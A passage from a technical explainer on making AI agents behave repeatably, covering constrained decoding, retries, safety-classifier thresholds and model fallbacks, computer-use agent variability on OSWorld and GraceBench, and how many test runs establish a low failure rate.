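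new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of all permitted tokens

Suppose the refund agent is about to name an action. The model gives "refund" a probability of 0.30, "escalate" 0.15, "deny" 0.05, and "Sure", the start of a chatty sentence, 0.50. The grammar permits only the three actions, so their probabilities rise to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A refund is still twice as likely as an escalation. Two runs would now pick the same token 46 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent, so most of the variation remains.

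A grammar can also change the balance between valid outputs, because the software removes tokens one position at a time. Suppose the model writes "refund" as two tokens, "re" and "fund". Without a grammar, it starts with "re" half the time and "escalate" the other half, and it follows "re" with "fund" 10 per cent of the time and "ply" the rest. If the grammar has no "reply" action, the software still permits "re", because it could begin "refund", but then permits only "fund", so the agent gives a refund half the time. If the software instead let the model write freely and discarded invalid outputs, refunds would make up 9 per cent of those left. Developers should therefore test an agent with its grammar switched on.

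A call can fit the grammar and still have the wrong content, such as a refund of 400 dollars instead of 40. The developer could cap the amount, but the right amount depends on the customer's order. If the grammar has no action for unclear cases, the model has to pick one that doesn't suit the case. A reply can also reach its length limit before the call is complete, so the software still needs a way to handle broken calls.

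### Templates that ask for a structure

A prompt template puts the request in a set form before the model reads it and often asks for a structured answer. Unlike a grammar, it doesn't rule out any tokens, so it can make that structure likely but can't guarantee it.

In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) tested a template with instructions to separate facts, inferences and emotional signals before choosing an action. Across their main experiments, 98.4 per cent of the models' replies were valid. For an agent that makes thousands of tool calls, the other 1.6 per cent would regularly cause errors.

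A follow-up test checked whether the categories mattered or whether any template would work. Twelve models from four companies answered eight Korean-language dilemmas from student life, ten times each. Three sham templates had the same number of fields as the real one, but their labels had nothing to do with reasoning.

| Fields in the template | Similarity of repeated answers | Decisions that changed |
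|---|---|---|
| No template | 0.952 | 8.0% |
| Sham: colour, animal, weather, food, mood | 0.962 | 8.2% |
| Sham: time, place, participant, activity, object | 0.962 | 41.9% |
| Sham: meaningless symbols | 0.962 | 11.6% |
| Facts, inferences and emotions | 0.974 | 6.9% |

The similarity score compares the meaning of each answer with the average of all ten, and a score of 1 means a complete match. Lee and Park attribute about 45 per cent of the real template's gain to having any structure at all and 55 per cent to the template's categories.

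The 45 per cent may be mostly an artefact, because a template puts the same field names into every answer, which raises the similarity score even if the content varies. When Lee and Park removed the field names before scoring in a related test, a plain structured format no longer had any benefit, but the categories still did. Models instructed to separate facts, inferences and emotions in ordinary prose scored 0.981, compared with 0.960 for models without any such instruction.

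The evidence on decisions is weaker. The 6.9 per cent comes from a version of the template that also feeds the model's first structured answer into a second round. Without that step, the rate was 38.5 per cent. According to the notes to the results, the figures for the other four conditions are single-turn, so the fairer comparison may be 38.5 per cent with the template against 8.0 per cent without one. Carrying the earlier answer forward seems to have kept decisions steady, and a developer can do that without these categories.

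In a smaller test, the template helped more when sampling was more random. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 lowered the similarity score by 0.041 without a template and by 0.019 with the full one. Lee and Park measured only consistency, so the more consistent answers could be worse. One of the two researchers has patent applications pending on the method.

### Retries change what gets through

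When an output fails a check, the software can run the model again or send the case elsewhere, and this choice can change customers' results even if the model and the rule stay the same. Suppose that, on one kind of request, the refund agent issues a valid refund 60 per cent of the time, escalates to staff 20 per cent of the time, and attempts a refund above the limit 20 per cent of the time. If the software retries until an output passes, 75 per cent of customers get a refund and 25 per cent go to staff. If it sends every failed attempt straight to staff, 60 per cent get a refund and 40 per cent go to staff.

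In this example, at least one of three independent attempts passes 99.2 per cent of the time. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, more attempts won't help, and a retry with the same prompt and seed may reproduce the rejected text. For this reason, developers often add the error message to the prompt, which changes the probabilities for the next attempt.

Retries are riskier when the check makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every good output and 5 per cent of bad ones. If half of the model's attempts are good, about 5 per cent of the accepted outputs are bad. If only 5 per cent of the attempts are good, as on a very hard request, 49 per cent of the accepted outputs are bad. More retries raise the number of outputs that pass but leave this share unchanged.

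### How learned classifiers are trained

A fixed rule can't express some properties, such as whether a reply gives someone meaningful help with a chemical weapon. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained language models at Anthropic to judge this. They began with a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They called this list a constitution, though it is separate from the document about Claude's character.

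A language model then wrote requests and replies for both sides of the list. The researchers translated and paraphrased these to add variety, and mixed in harmless requests so that the classifiers would not block too much. They fine-tuned two classifiers on this data. The input classifier judges the whole prompt. The output classifier updates its score after every token to estimate whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply.

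In automated tests, the guarded system refused more than 95 per cent of attempts to obtain restricted information, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. That rate was measured on one set of attempts, and the protection is less certain than a payment limit. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 per cent more computation.

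Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system much cheaper. Their first stage is a linear probe, which computes a score from the internal activations that the main model has already produced:

probability of harm = σ(w · activations + b)

Here w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. By one estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't block a harmless reply.

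The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Because flagged traffic gets a second check instead of a refusal, the developer can set the probe's threshold low.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused |
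|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the final system adds about 1 per cent to computation and cuts refusals of harmless requests by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The drop in refusals looks much smaller in the paper's table, where the team's own version of the earlier design refused 0.073 per cent. The final system refused about a third less than that, and slightly more than the two designs in between. The reduction in computation is much clearer. The 0.05 per cent also includes any requests that the system was right to refuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be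 lower.

### How a threshold can reduce repeatability

Suppose a shop's classifier blocks any reply that scores above 0.50. The refund agent handles the same request from two customers and writes drafts that differ by a few words. The classifier scores them 0.49 and 0.51, so the first customer receives the reply and the second gets an error. Without the filter, both would have received the same decision in slightly different words.

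This can happen even if the classifier always gives identical text the same score. If the drafts for a request average 0.50, with scores spread evenly on both sides, the filter blocks half of them and two runs agree only half the time. If the drafts average 0.46 and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the filter blocks about 2 per cent and two runs agree about 96 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would fix the problem for the first request but create it for requests whose drafts score close to 0.60.

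A classifier that scores a reply after every token adds another source of variation. One high score stops the reply, so a longer reply has more chances of crossing the threshold than a shorter one with the same meaning.

Using two thresholds can reduce the problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system in which a probe settles the clear cases and a model that needs more compute handles those scoring between the thresholds. If the shop set its thresholds at 0.40 and 0.60, both drafts would go to the second model, which might treat them alike. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more cases to the second model and so uses more compute. The second model also has to make a yes-or-no decision, so some requests will still fall near its threshold.

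### What small error rates cost over a long task

A filter may check an agent at every step, so the chance of a wrongful block grows with the length of the task. Sharma and colleagues reported extra refusals of close to 0.4 per cent for chat traffic. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of an agent's steps, and the errors were independent, it would stop 18 per cent of 50-step tasks (1 − 0.996^50). At 0.05 per cent, it would stop 2.5 per cent. At the higher rate, the chance that five runs of the same 50-step task all finish without a block is 37 per cent.

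Real errors probably cluster. If a customer's message contains a phrase that the classifier mistakes for something harmful, the phrase stays in the agent's history and can trigger the filter again at the next step. In the extreme case, the filter blocks every step of 0.4 per cent of tasks and no steps of the others. It then stops far fewer tasks than scattered errors would, but rerunning an affected task won't help unless the developer changes the filter or the input. Retries fix only scattered errors, so a developer needs to know which pattern applies.

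Text the user didn't write can trigger a block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the safety checks on the Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory. An agent that gets different search results on two runs could therefore be blocked on only one of them.

### When a different model answers

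Some filters pass a blocked request to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its classifiers linked to certain risky subjects went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

The average fallback rate across all users can differ greatly from the rate for one kind of work. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows that Fable 5 fell back on 100 per cent of the ProgramBench benchmark. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. The rate can also change while the main model stays the same. An August 2026 update cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*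 (2026).

In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model after a fallback unless the user switches back, so one block can change the probabilities behind every later step. Developers using Anthropic's API have to enable fallbacks themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they name a second model in the request and the service handles the retry. Without this setting, a blocked request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, which an agent's software could mistake for a finished answer.

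Anyone measuring repeatability should record which model wrote each reply. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, records this automatically, according to the institute's *Fallbacks* page. Without this record, a developer might attribute a difference between replies to the main model's random sampling when a switch to another model caused it.

### Confining the model to part of a coded workflow

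Developers can also write most of a process as ordinary code and use a model only for the steps that need one. Mandl and colleagues call their version a Deterministic Envelope. It starts from an approved state, such as a customer's order. The model can then work in any way, but its result stays provisional until it passes an exit check. The developer sets the conditions for that check in advance, and the model can't change them.

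The developer first decides which differences between results matter. If π(y) is the list of properties of a result y that later steps depend on, two results count as equivalent when

π(y) = π(y′)

For the shop, π might include the order number, the amount and the payment method. Two runs that refund 40 dollars for the same order to the same card would then be equivalent, even if their emails are worded differently.

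Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has to make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. The exit check has seven conditions, including that all existing tests pass and that the agent adds no unapproved software library. Of three imagined runs, two pass with differently structured code and count as equivalent. The third fails because it uses an unapproved library. The check guarantees only the properties the developer thought to include. For example, no condition covers account numbers in lower-case letters, so one accepted version could allow them and another reject them.

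The best place for the check depends on whether the software can undo an action. A coding agent can work freely on a separate copy of the code because the developer can throw it away. A refund is harder to reverse, so the check has to come before the payment. For actions that are both irreversible and hard to check, Mandl and colleagues recommend human approval or leaving the model out.

Coding agents place their checks at different points. Mandl and colleagues compared the companies' documentation in October 2026. In the table below, a sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach.

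| System | What confines the agent | Who or what approves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Checks on individual actions, plus a sandbox | A person, a rule or a classifier |
| OpenAI Codex | A sandbox, with approval for going beyond it | A person or a policy |
| Gemini CLI | An optional sandbox; the user must trust the folder first | A person or a preset approval mode |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | A separate copy of the code, with limited network access | A reviewer, before the changes join the main code |
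| OpenAPPA | Checks before each tool call and on the data it returns | Mainly fixed policies |

Fixed rules and sandboxes give the same result each time, while people and classifiers may not. If a classifier approves an agent's actions, the exit check can have the same threshold problem as any other learned filter. Mandl and colleagues propose a design but report no experiment, so their work doesn't show how much these arrangements improve repeatability.

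Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested a related design. Two small open-weight models each had to calculate expected losses on 12 loans and classify 10 contract clauses. In the first version of the workflow, the code set the order of four steps, allowed one tool at each step, checked the tool's output, and retried a limited number of times. The second version also made the model submit a plan in a set format before using any tool. Dhage ran every combination 100 times and counted the runs whose complete record matched the most common one.

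| Task and model | No workflow | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The fixed steps alone clearly helped in one case and made the score worse in two. The score got worse because the models worded their plans differently between runs. One run might write "load_document" and another "Load Document", which counted as a mismatch even if everything else was the same. In successful runs, the tools, steps and final outputs were already nearly identical with or without the workflow.

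The checked plan therefore improved the records more than the agents' behaviour. Once a plan passed the check, the software logged a standard version instead of the model's own wording, so differences in phrasing no longer appeared in the records. This helps an auditor comparing records, but a customer would notice little change. The abstract also overstates the result. It reports a perfect score in all four cases, but Qwen scored 98 per cent on the loan task because it failed to call a required tool in two runs.

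The full workflow used 15 to 17 per cent fewer tokens than no workflow. Qwen ran 14 to 25 per cent faster with it, but Gemma ran 41 to 47 per cent slower, probably because Gemma's plans failed the check more often and it had to rewrite them.

Both tasks followed fixed rules, so an ordinary program could have done them. Mandl and colleagues advise developers to consider that option first. They cite an approach called Compiled AI, in which a model writes a program in advance, the developer validates it, and the program then runs without the model. Nothing is sampled at run time, so the same input gives the same result. For the shop, such a program could check the order and calculate the refund, but a model would still have to work out from the customer's message that the lamp arrived broken.

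## Does an agent act the same when the screen looks the same?

An agent often acts differently on two screens that look the same to a person, because they usually differ in ways that change the model's input. For example, the clock shows a different time, a notification has appeared, or a page is still loading. Each screenshot also influences the next action, and so the next screenshot.

So far the shop's refund agent has used tools that return text. If the order system has no such tools, the agent has to use the screen as a person would, by looking at a screenshot, choosing where to click or what to type, and then looking at a new screenshot. Researchers call an agent that works this way a computer-use agent or a GUI (graphical user interface) agent.

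### Three ways for screens to match

The strictest test is whether two screens match pixel for pixel. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) restored a desktop to the same saved state twice, one minute apart, and the first screenshots already differed. Clocks, notifications, cursor animation, web content and font smoothing can cause this. During a run, loading times, leftover text selections and unrelated dialogs add more differences. In one example, two runs took the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores.

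A looser test compares the lists that browsers and operating systems keep of the buttons, fields and labels on screen. Changing the wallpaper does not change these lists. A clock may still appear in them as text, so the comparison has to ignore some entries.

Under the loosest test, two states match if any action the agent might take would have the same task-relevant result in both. For a refund, the order number, amount and payment status matter, but the time on the clock doesn't unless the returns period ends at midnight. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in *How GUI Agents Fail* to map ten phone apps. They merged duplicates and ignored unstable text, which reduced 3,265 recorded screens to 2,909 distinct states, and then reviewed the maps by hand.

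The screen can also look the same when the underlying state is different. If a colleague has just refunded an order, a page that the agent opened earlier may still show it as not refunded. The agent could then see the same screen in two runs and click the same button, but refund the customer twice in one of them.

The developer cares about the loosest kind of match between screens, but a model that works from screenshots takes pixels as input. A new clock time changes that input, as the date in a prompt template did in the GPU tests described earlier. Batch-invariant inference can't stop that change from affecting the output, because it guarantees the same output only for the same input.

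### Ten attempts at each task

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. A script checks the result of each task. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5 in Agent S3, a program that runs the model in a loop. In ten attempts at each task, it solved about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 per cent every time, so its success varied between attempts on about 42 per cent of the tasks.

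Yang and colleagues ran six models three times each on 361 OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 15 steps per run. They counted a task as flipping if at least one run scored zero and at least one scored above zero.

| Model | Average score | Tasks that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.6% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.5% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 37.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.5% | 12.7% |
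| GPT-5 | 55.2% | 12.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 30.7% | 11.8% |

One of the weakest models had the fewest flips, because consistent failure doesn't count as a flip. The rates are well below 42 per cent partly because three runs give a task fewer chances to flip than ten do. A task with a 90 per cent success rate would give mixed results in 27 per cent of three-run tests and 65 per cent of ten-run tests.

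Newer models succeed more often, so their results have less room to vary between runs. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times at low reasoning effort on 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld. Its score averaged 90.8 per cent and varied by only about 1.8 points between runs, although that doesn't show how many individual tasks changed between success and failure. Most of the experiments below used older models, so the effects they found may be smaller in the best current agents.

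### Why removing randomness can make failure permanent

To test whether random sampling caused the inconsistency, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three small open models at temperature zero with batch-invariant inference. In a further test, they had each agent write a plan from the first screenshot and follow it in every run. The table shows how often all three runs of a task succeeded.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Deterministic decoding | Deterministic decoding and a fixed plan |
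|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Deterministic decoding helped UI-TARS and one other model but hurt Qwen, and all three changes were statistically significant. The fixed plan reversed Qwen's decline but removed most of UI-TARS's gain.

Qwen's results still varied between runs when deterministic decoding removed the sampling. It succeeded in 29.3 per cent of single runs, but in all three runs on only 16.6 per cent of tasks. If nothing else had differed, all three runs of a task would have ended the same way and the two rates would have been equal. The remaining variation most likely came from the desktop.

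To illustrate Qwen's result, suppose the refund agent clicks just beside the "Refund" button. Nothing happens, so the next screenshot looks almost the same. An agent that always takes its most probable action may keep clicking the same spot until it runs out of steps, whereas random sampling gives it a chance to try something else.

Suppose an agent gives the right click a probability of 30 per cent and a wrong click a higher one, and wrong clicks do no harm. If the agent samples from these probabilities and has five tries, it will hit the button 83 per cent of the time, so three runs will all succeed 58 per cent of the time. If it always picks the most probable click, it will never succeed. Now suppose the right click has a probability of 70 per cent, but a wrong click permanently closes the order. Three sampled runs will all succeed only 34 per cent of the time, while an agent that always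 picks the most probable click will succeed every time.

Removing randomness should therefore help when the model's first choice is right and hurt when the agent needs to recover from a bad one. This would explain the mixed results, though the experiment did not test it directly. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues similarly suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt to small changes on the screen. However, a failed click stays in the agent's history, so a capable model may change its approach even at temperature zero.

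### A different wallpaper and a moved dock

In another experiment, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only the look of the desktop. One version had a larger cursor, the dock at the bottom, different icons and Tokyo time. The other had a new wallpaper, a smaller cursor, the dock on the right, a third set of icons and London time. They compared three runs on the original desktop with one run on each of the three desktops, the original and the two altered versions.

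For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded fell from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent, a net loss of 20 tasks. Its average single-run success rate fell less, from 70.2 to 67.5 per cent. For GPT-5, the share of tasks with three successes fell from 45.4 to 41.6 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. The share for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, barely changed (35.7 to 35.5 per cent), perhaps because the model was already inconsistent on the original desktop.

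The researchers describe all these changes as cosmetic, but a new time zone can change the date as well as the time, which could matter in a few tasks. They also changed everything at once, so the results don't show whether the agents were more sensitive to the dock, the icons or something else. A shop that tests its agent on one computer and deploys it on staff laptops would introduce many such differences.

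### Clearer instructions

An agent given an ambiguous request can pick a different reasonable interpretation in each run, as happened with Yagubyan's vague office tasks. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to add a note to a slide, which could mean a comment or the speaker notes. In another, it has to make Times New Roman the default font, which could mean for one document or for all future ones.

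Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 read each task's scoring script and add the missing details to the instruction. They also tested two kinds of retry, each with up to five further attempts. In one, the agent learned only that it had failed, and in the other, a simulated user explained what was wrong. The figures are again the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

| Model | Original instruction | Clearer instruction | Retry after "failed" | Retry after an explanation |
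|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with a clear instruction worked slightly better than repeated attempts with a vague one. Kimi gained much more from retries, which suggests that many of its failures were mistakes it could correct rather than misunderstandings.

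Some of the improvement came from exposing faults in the benchmark. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but its script accepted exactly three. When the rewritten instruction asked for three addresses, the agent succeeded in all three runs instead of none. A person who wanted five addresses would be worse off. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, mostly because the new wording had made the task impossible.

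The explanations after a failure also relied on the scoring script, so they were more precise than most customers could give. A shop can get part of the benefit by letting its agent ask a question before it clicks anything, such as whether the customer wants the money on a card or as store credit.

### Reaching the same result by different routes

A successful run can contain detours that the final result doesn't reveal. Zhang and colleagues built GraceBench to detect them in 169 tasks on real Android phones. For each task, they drew a map of the relevant app screens and the actions that connect them, including alternative valid routes. An automated evaluator then used video of each run to place every step on the map.

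The evaluator gave each step one of four labels. The agent was on a valid path, had made no progress, had deviated from the path or had returned to it. Three of the measures are:

- The deviation rate is the share of steps that leave the valid paths.
- The loop burden is the share of steps spent in repeated, unproductive actions, counted only in runs that contain a loop.
- Recovery ability averages a score for each detour, which is 0 if the agent never returns and 1 divided by the number of steps it takes if it does.

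Suppose the refund agent takes ten steps, opens the wrong customer's page at step four, strays further at step five and returns to the correct path at step six. Its deviation rate is 0.20 and its recovery ability is 0.50, although the refund may still be correct.

Eleven models attempted every task at temperature zero, once with a short instruction and once with a detailed one. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51.24 per cent contained a deviation or a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, at 63.9 per cent, but the lowest recovery score. That score covers only runs in which an agent went astray, and a strong agent may go astray mainly in the hardest situations, so the low score doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was the least dependable.

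Loops appeared in about 65 per cent of failed runs and in 21 to 27 per cent of successful ones. This fits the idea that deterministic agents get stuck, but GraceBench did not repeat the runs at a higher temperature, so the loops may have had other causes. It also ran each combination of model, task and instruction only once, so it measures how steady a single run is, not how closely repeated runs match.

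Its results are still useful for predicting behaviour. Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into two halves and ranked the models by deviation rate on each. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.92, so a model that deviates more often than others on one set of tasks tends to do so on another. Automated evaluators supplied the labels, and people checked a 10 per cent sample.

A detour is harmless to the shop if the agent only opens and closes the wrong page. It matters if the agent edits the wrong customer's address before issuing a correct refund, because checking only the refund would miss the edit.

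### When the screen changes during a decision

Even two identical screenshots can lead to different results if the screen changes before the agent acts. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways in which timing can cause a failure, illustrated here with the refund agent:

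- **Missed:** a duplicate-refund warning appears and vanishes between two screenshots.
- **Stale:** the refund amount changes and a newer screenshot shows it, but the agent acts on the old one.
- **Invalidated:** the agent sends a correct click, but a banner pushes the button down before the click arrives.
- **Late:** the page times out before the click arrives.

Chen and Wang built five small tasks to separate timing errors from other mistakes and ran each under three conditions. In Paused, the screen stays frozen while the model chooses an action. In Replay, the agent sees the screen change, but an action that was correct at the start still counts. In Live, the action has to be correct when the application receives it.

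One task requires clicking a notification within four seconds. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial but failed in every Live trial because its response took 5.3 seconds. Another task requires clicking a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second. The agent met the deadline but missed every time in Live because it aimed at the balloon's old position.

They then compared three ways to handle a screen change that happens while the agent is deciding what to do. The agent could keep its original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or keep the intended action and update only its details, such as the click position. The table gives successes in 100 trials.

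| What changes | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again can turn a success into a failure, because the second decision takes several more seconds and the balloon keeps moving. Rerunning works when the screen changes once and then stays still. Updating a click position took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang wrote a separate update method for each kind of task. Updating the position also can't help when the action itself has become wrong, as in a trading task where a buy signal turned into a sell signal.

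Most of these scores are close to 0 or 100 because the experiment controlled when the screen changed. On an ordinary desktop, the timing of the change and the model's response time both vary, so the same click could work in one run and miss in the next. Deterministic inference can make the text of an action repeatable, but a busy server may still take longer to produce it.

### Waiting until the screen is ready

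Most agents pause for a fixed time after each action before they take the next screenshot. The official OSWorld scripts use pauses of 0 to 10 seconds. If the pause is two seconds and a page loads in 1.9 seconds in one run and 2.1 in the next, the agent sees a finished page the first time and a partly loaded one the second.

Aggarwal and colleagues show that a screenshot taken too soon after an action can miss its effect. Ordinary systems take two to three seconds to return a screenshot, which incidentally gives the application time to respond. A faster system cut the delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog, but the first screenshot didn't show it. The dialog appeared in the next screenshot, 5.8 seconds later, although the agent had done nothing in between.

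A page can stop moving while it waits for data, and a finished page can contain a ticking clock, so still pixels don't show that a screen is ready. Su and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to watch the screen. Their system, NightWatch, normally lets the agent continue when three conditions hold:

1. The screen has not changed noticeably for a minimum time.
2. The small model gives a high probability that the screen has settled.
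3. It gives a low probability that the screen is still loading.

NightWatch also interrupts the main model if a new dialog or error appears while the model is reasoning, and cancels a click if its target has disappeared. On 100 OSWorld tasks, it cut the time spent on everything except reasoning by 33 per cent. Success stayed about the same, at 68.0 per cent with NightWatch and 66.3 per cent without it. On 49 web tasks with changing screens, success rose from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent, a difference of about two tasks.

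Su and colleagues report average success and time saved, but they don't report how well runs agree. Waiting for a ready screen should remove one cause of variation. However, the small model can misjudge a screen, and its thresholds, like those of other learned filters, can make similar runs differ.

### Plans taken from earlier runs

A plan written from the first screenshot can't account for what the agent finds later, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried plans based on experience. They ran each task several times with clear instructions, had a model compare the successful and failed runs, and gave the resulting advice to the agent for the next set of runs. They repeated this process to refine the plan.

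For GPT-5, the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded rose from 57.6 per cent to 61.8 with the first plan and 65.1 with the second. Kimi's share rose from 38.2 per cent to 43.5 with the first plan, then slipped to 42.4 with the second. Claude's fell from 67.3 per cent to 63.2 with the first plan, then rose to 66.2 with the second. Claude often solved tasks by writing code, whose effects don't always show on the screen, so the researchers suspect that the model comparing the runs missed what Claude had done.

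The method needs several past attempts at the same task and a reliable record of which ones succeeded. A shop has both for routine refunds but not for an unusual complaint.

GraceBench's detailed instructions also served as a plan, because they described one valid route step by step. They lowered the deviation rate for 10 of the 11 models. But success rose for only four models, stayed the same for one and fell for six, so keeping an agent closer to a route didn't reliably help it succeed.

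### Interfaces designed for agents

A company that owns its order system can change the interface instead of the agent. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose four rules for this. They built pairs of interfaces with the same functions, one following ordinary design principles and the other also following one or more of the new rules. The table gives average success rates on tasks that used the redesigned parts.

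| Design rule | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA-7B | Agent S3 with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep important states clearly visible | 13 → 31% | 12 → 32% | 26 → 49% |
| Keep layouts and controls consistent | 26 → 38% | 13 → 23% | 18 → 45% |
| Give explicit controls for each step | 10 → 30% | 15 → 35% | 20 → 40% |
| Provide short instructions and ready-made procedures | 3 → 38% | 8 → 23% | 18 → 41% |
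| All four rules | 13 → 59% | 12 → 54% | 21 → 61% |

Some of the changes were simple. One version used larger buttons, and another used controls instead of dragging to rotate an image. For the refund system, the first rule might mean keeping "Refund sent" on the page instead of removing it after two seconds. An agent that sees only occasional screenshots could miss the message and send the refund again.

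The gains are large, but Liu and colleagues chose tasks that depended on the parts they had changed, so the average improvement across a whole application would be smaller. They also measured how often agents succeeded, not how often repeated runs agreed.

People who compared screenshots of the old and new versions mostly rated them equal in appearance and ease of use. This is some evidence that the redesign doesn't harm human users, but a test in which people did their own work with both versions would give stronger evidence.

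### Structured tools in place of screens

Giving the agent tools that return text avoids many of these problems. A tool might return an order's number, price and refund status in the same text whatever the wallpaper or window position. Many such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call functions in other software. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that adding MCP tools to screen control improved accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models.

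Tools do not help every model. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), the same tools raised the success rate of a model that reasons before it acts by 4.0 percentage points and lowered that of a non-reasoning model by 5.9. Models also often ignored the tools. In the media player VLC, tools could help with 16 of 17 tasks, but the tested model never called one. Offering both tools and screen control could make an agent less repeatable if it uses a tool in one run and clicks through the screen in the next. A developer can prevent this by removing screen control for any action that a tool covers.

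*ComponentBench* (2026) ran four models on the same 278 tasks, twice with screenshots alone and twice with a browser interface that provides structured tools. With screenshots, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5 per cent of the tasks in each run, yet 17.3 per cent of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. With the browser tools, it passed 86.7 per cent on average, and 7.9 per cent changed.

The higher success rate can account for nearly all of that drop. If each result were an independent draw at the average success rate, the result would change between two runs on 49.9 per cent of tasks with screenshots and 23.1 per cent with the tools. The observed figures are about a third of these in both cases. A tool that doesn't improve a model's success rate may therefore not make it any more repeatable.

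## How is repeatable behaviour tested before release and kept afterwards?

Before release, a developer can test an agent's repeatability by running it many times on varied requests and checking what it did. Testing has to continue after release, because the service behind an agent can change while the model's name stays the same.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent 30 times and it never pays a wrong amount. An agent that pays a wrong amount in 5 per cent of runs would still have a 21 per cent chance of passing that test, so the result is weak evidence of a low failure rate.

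If an agent fails at rate q, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After thirty runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

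| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

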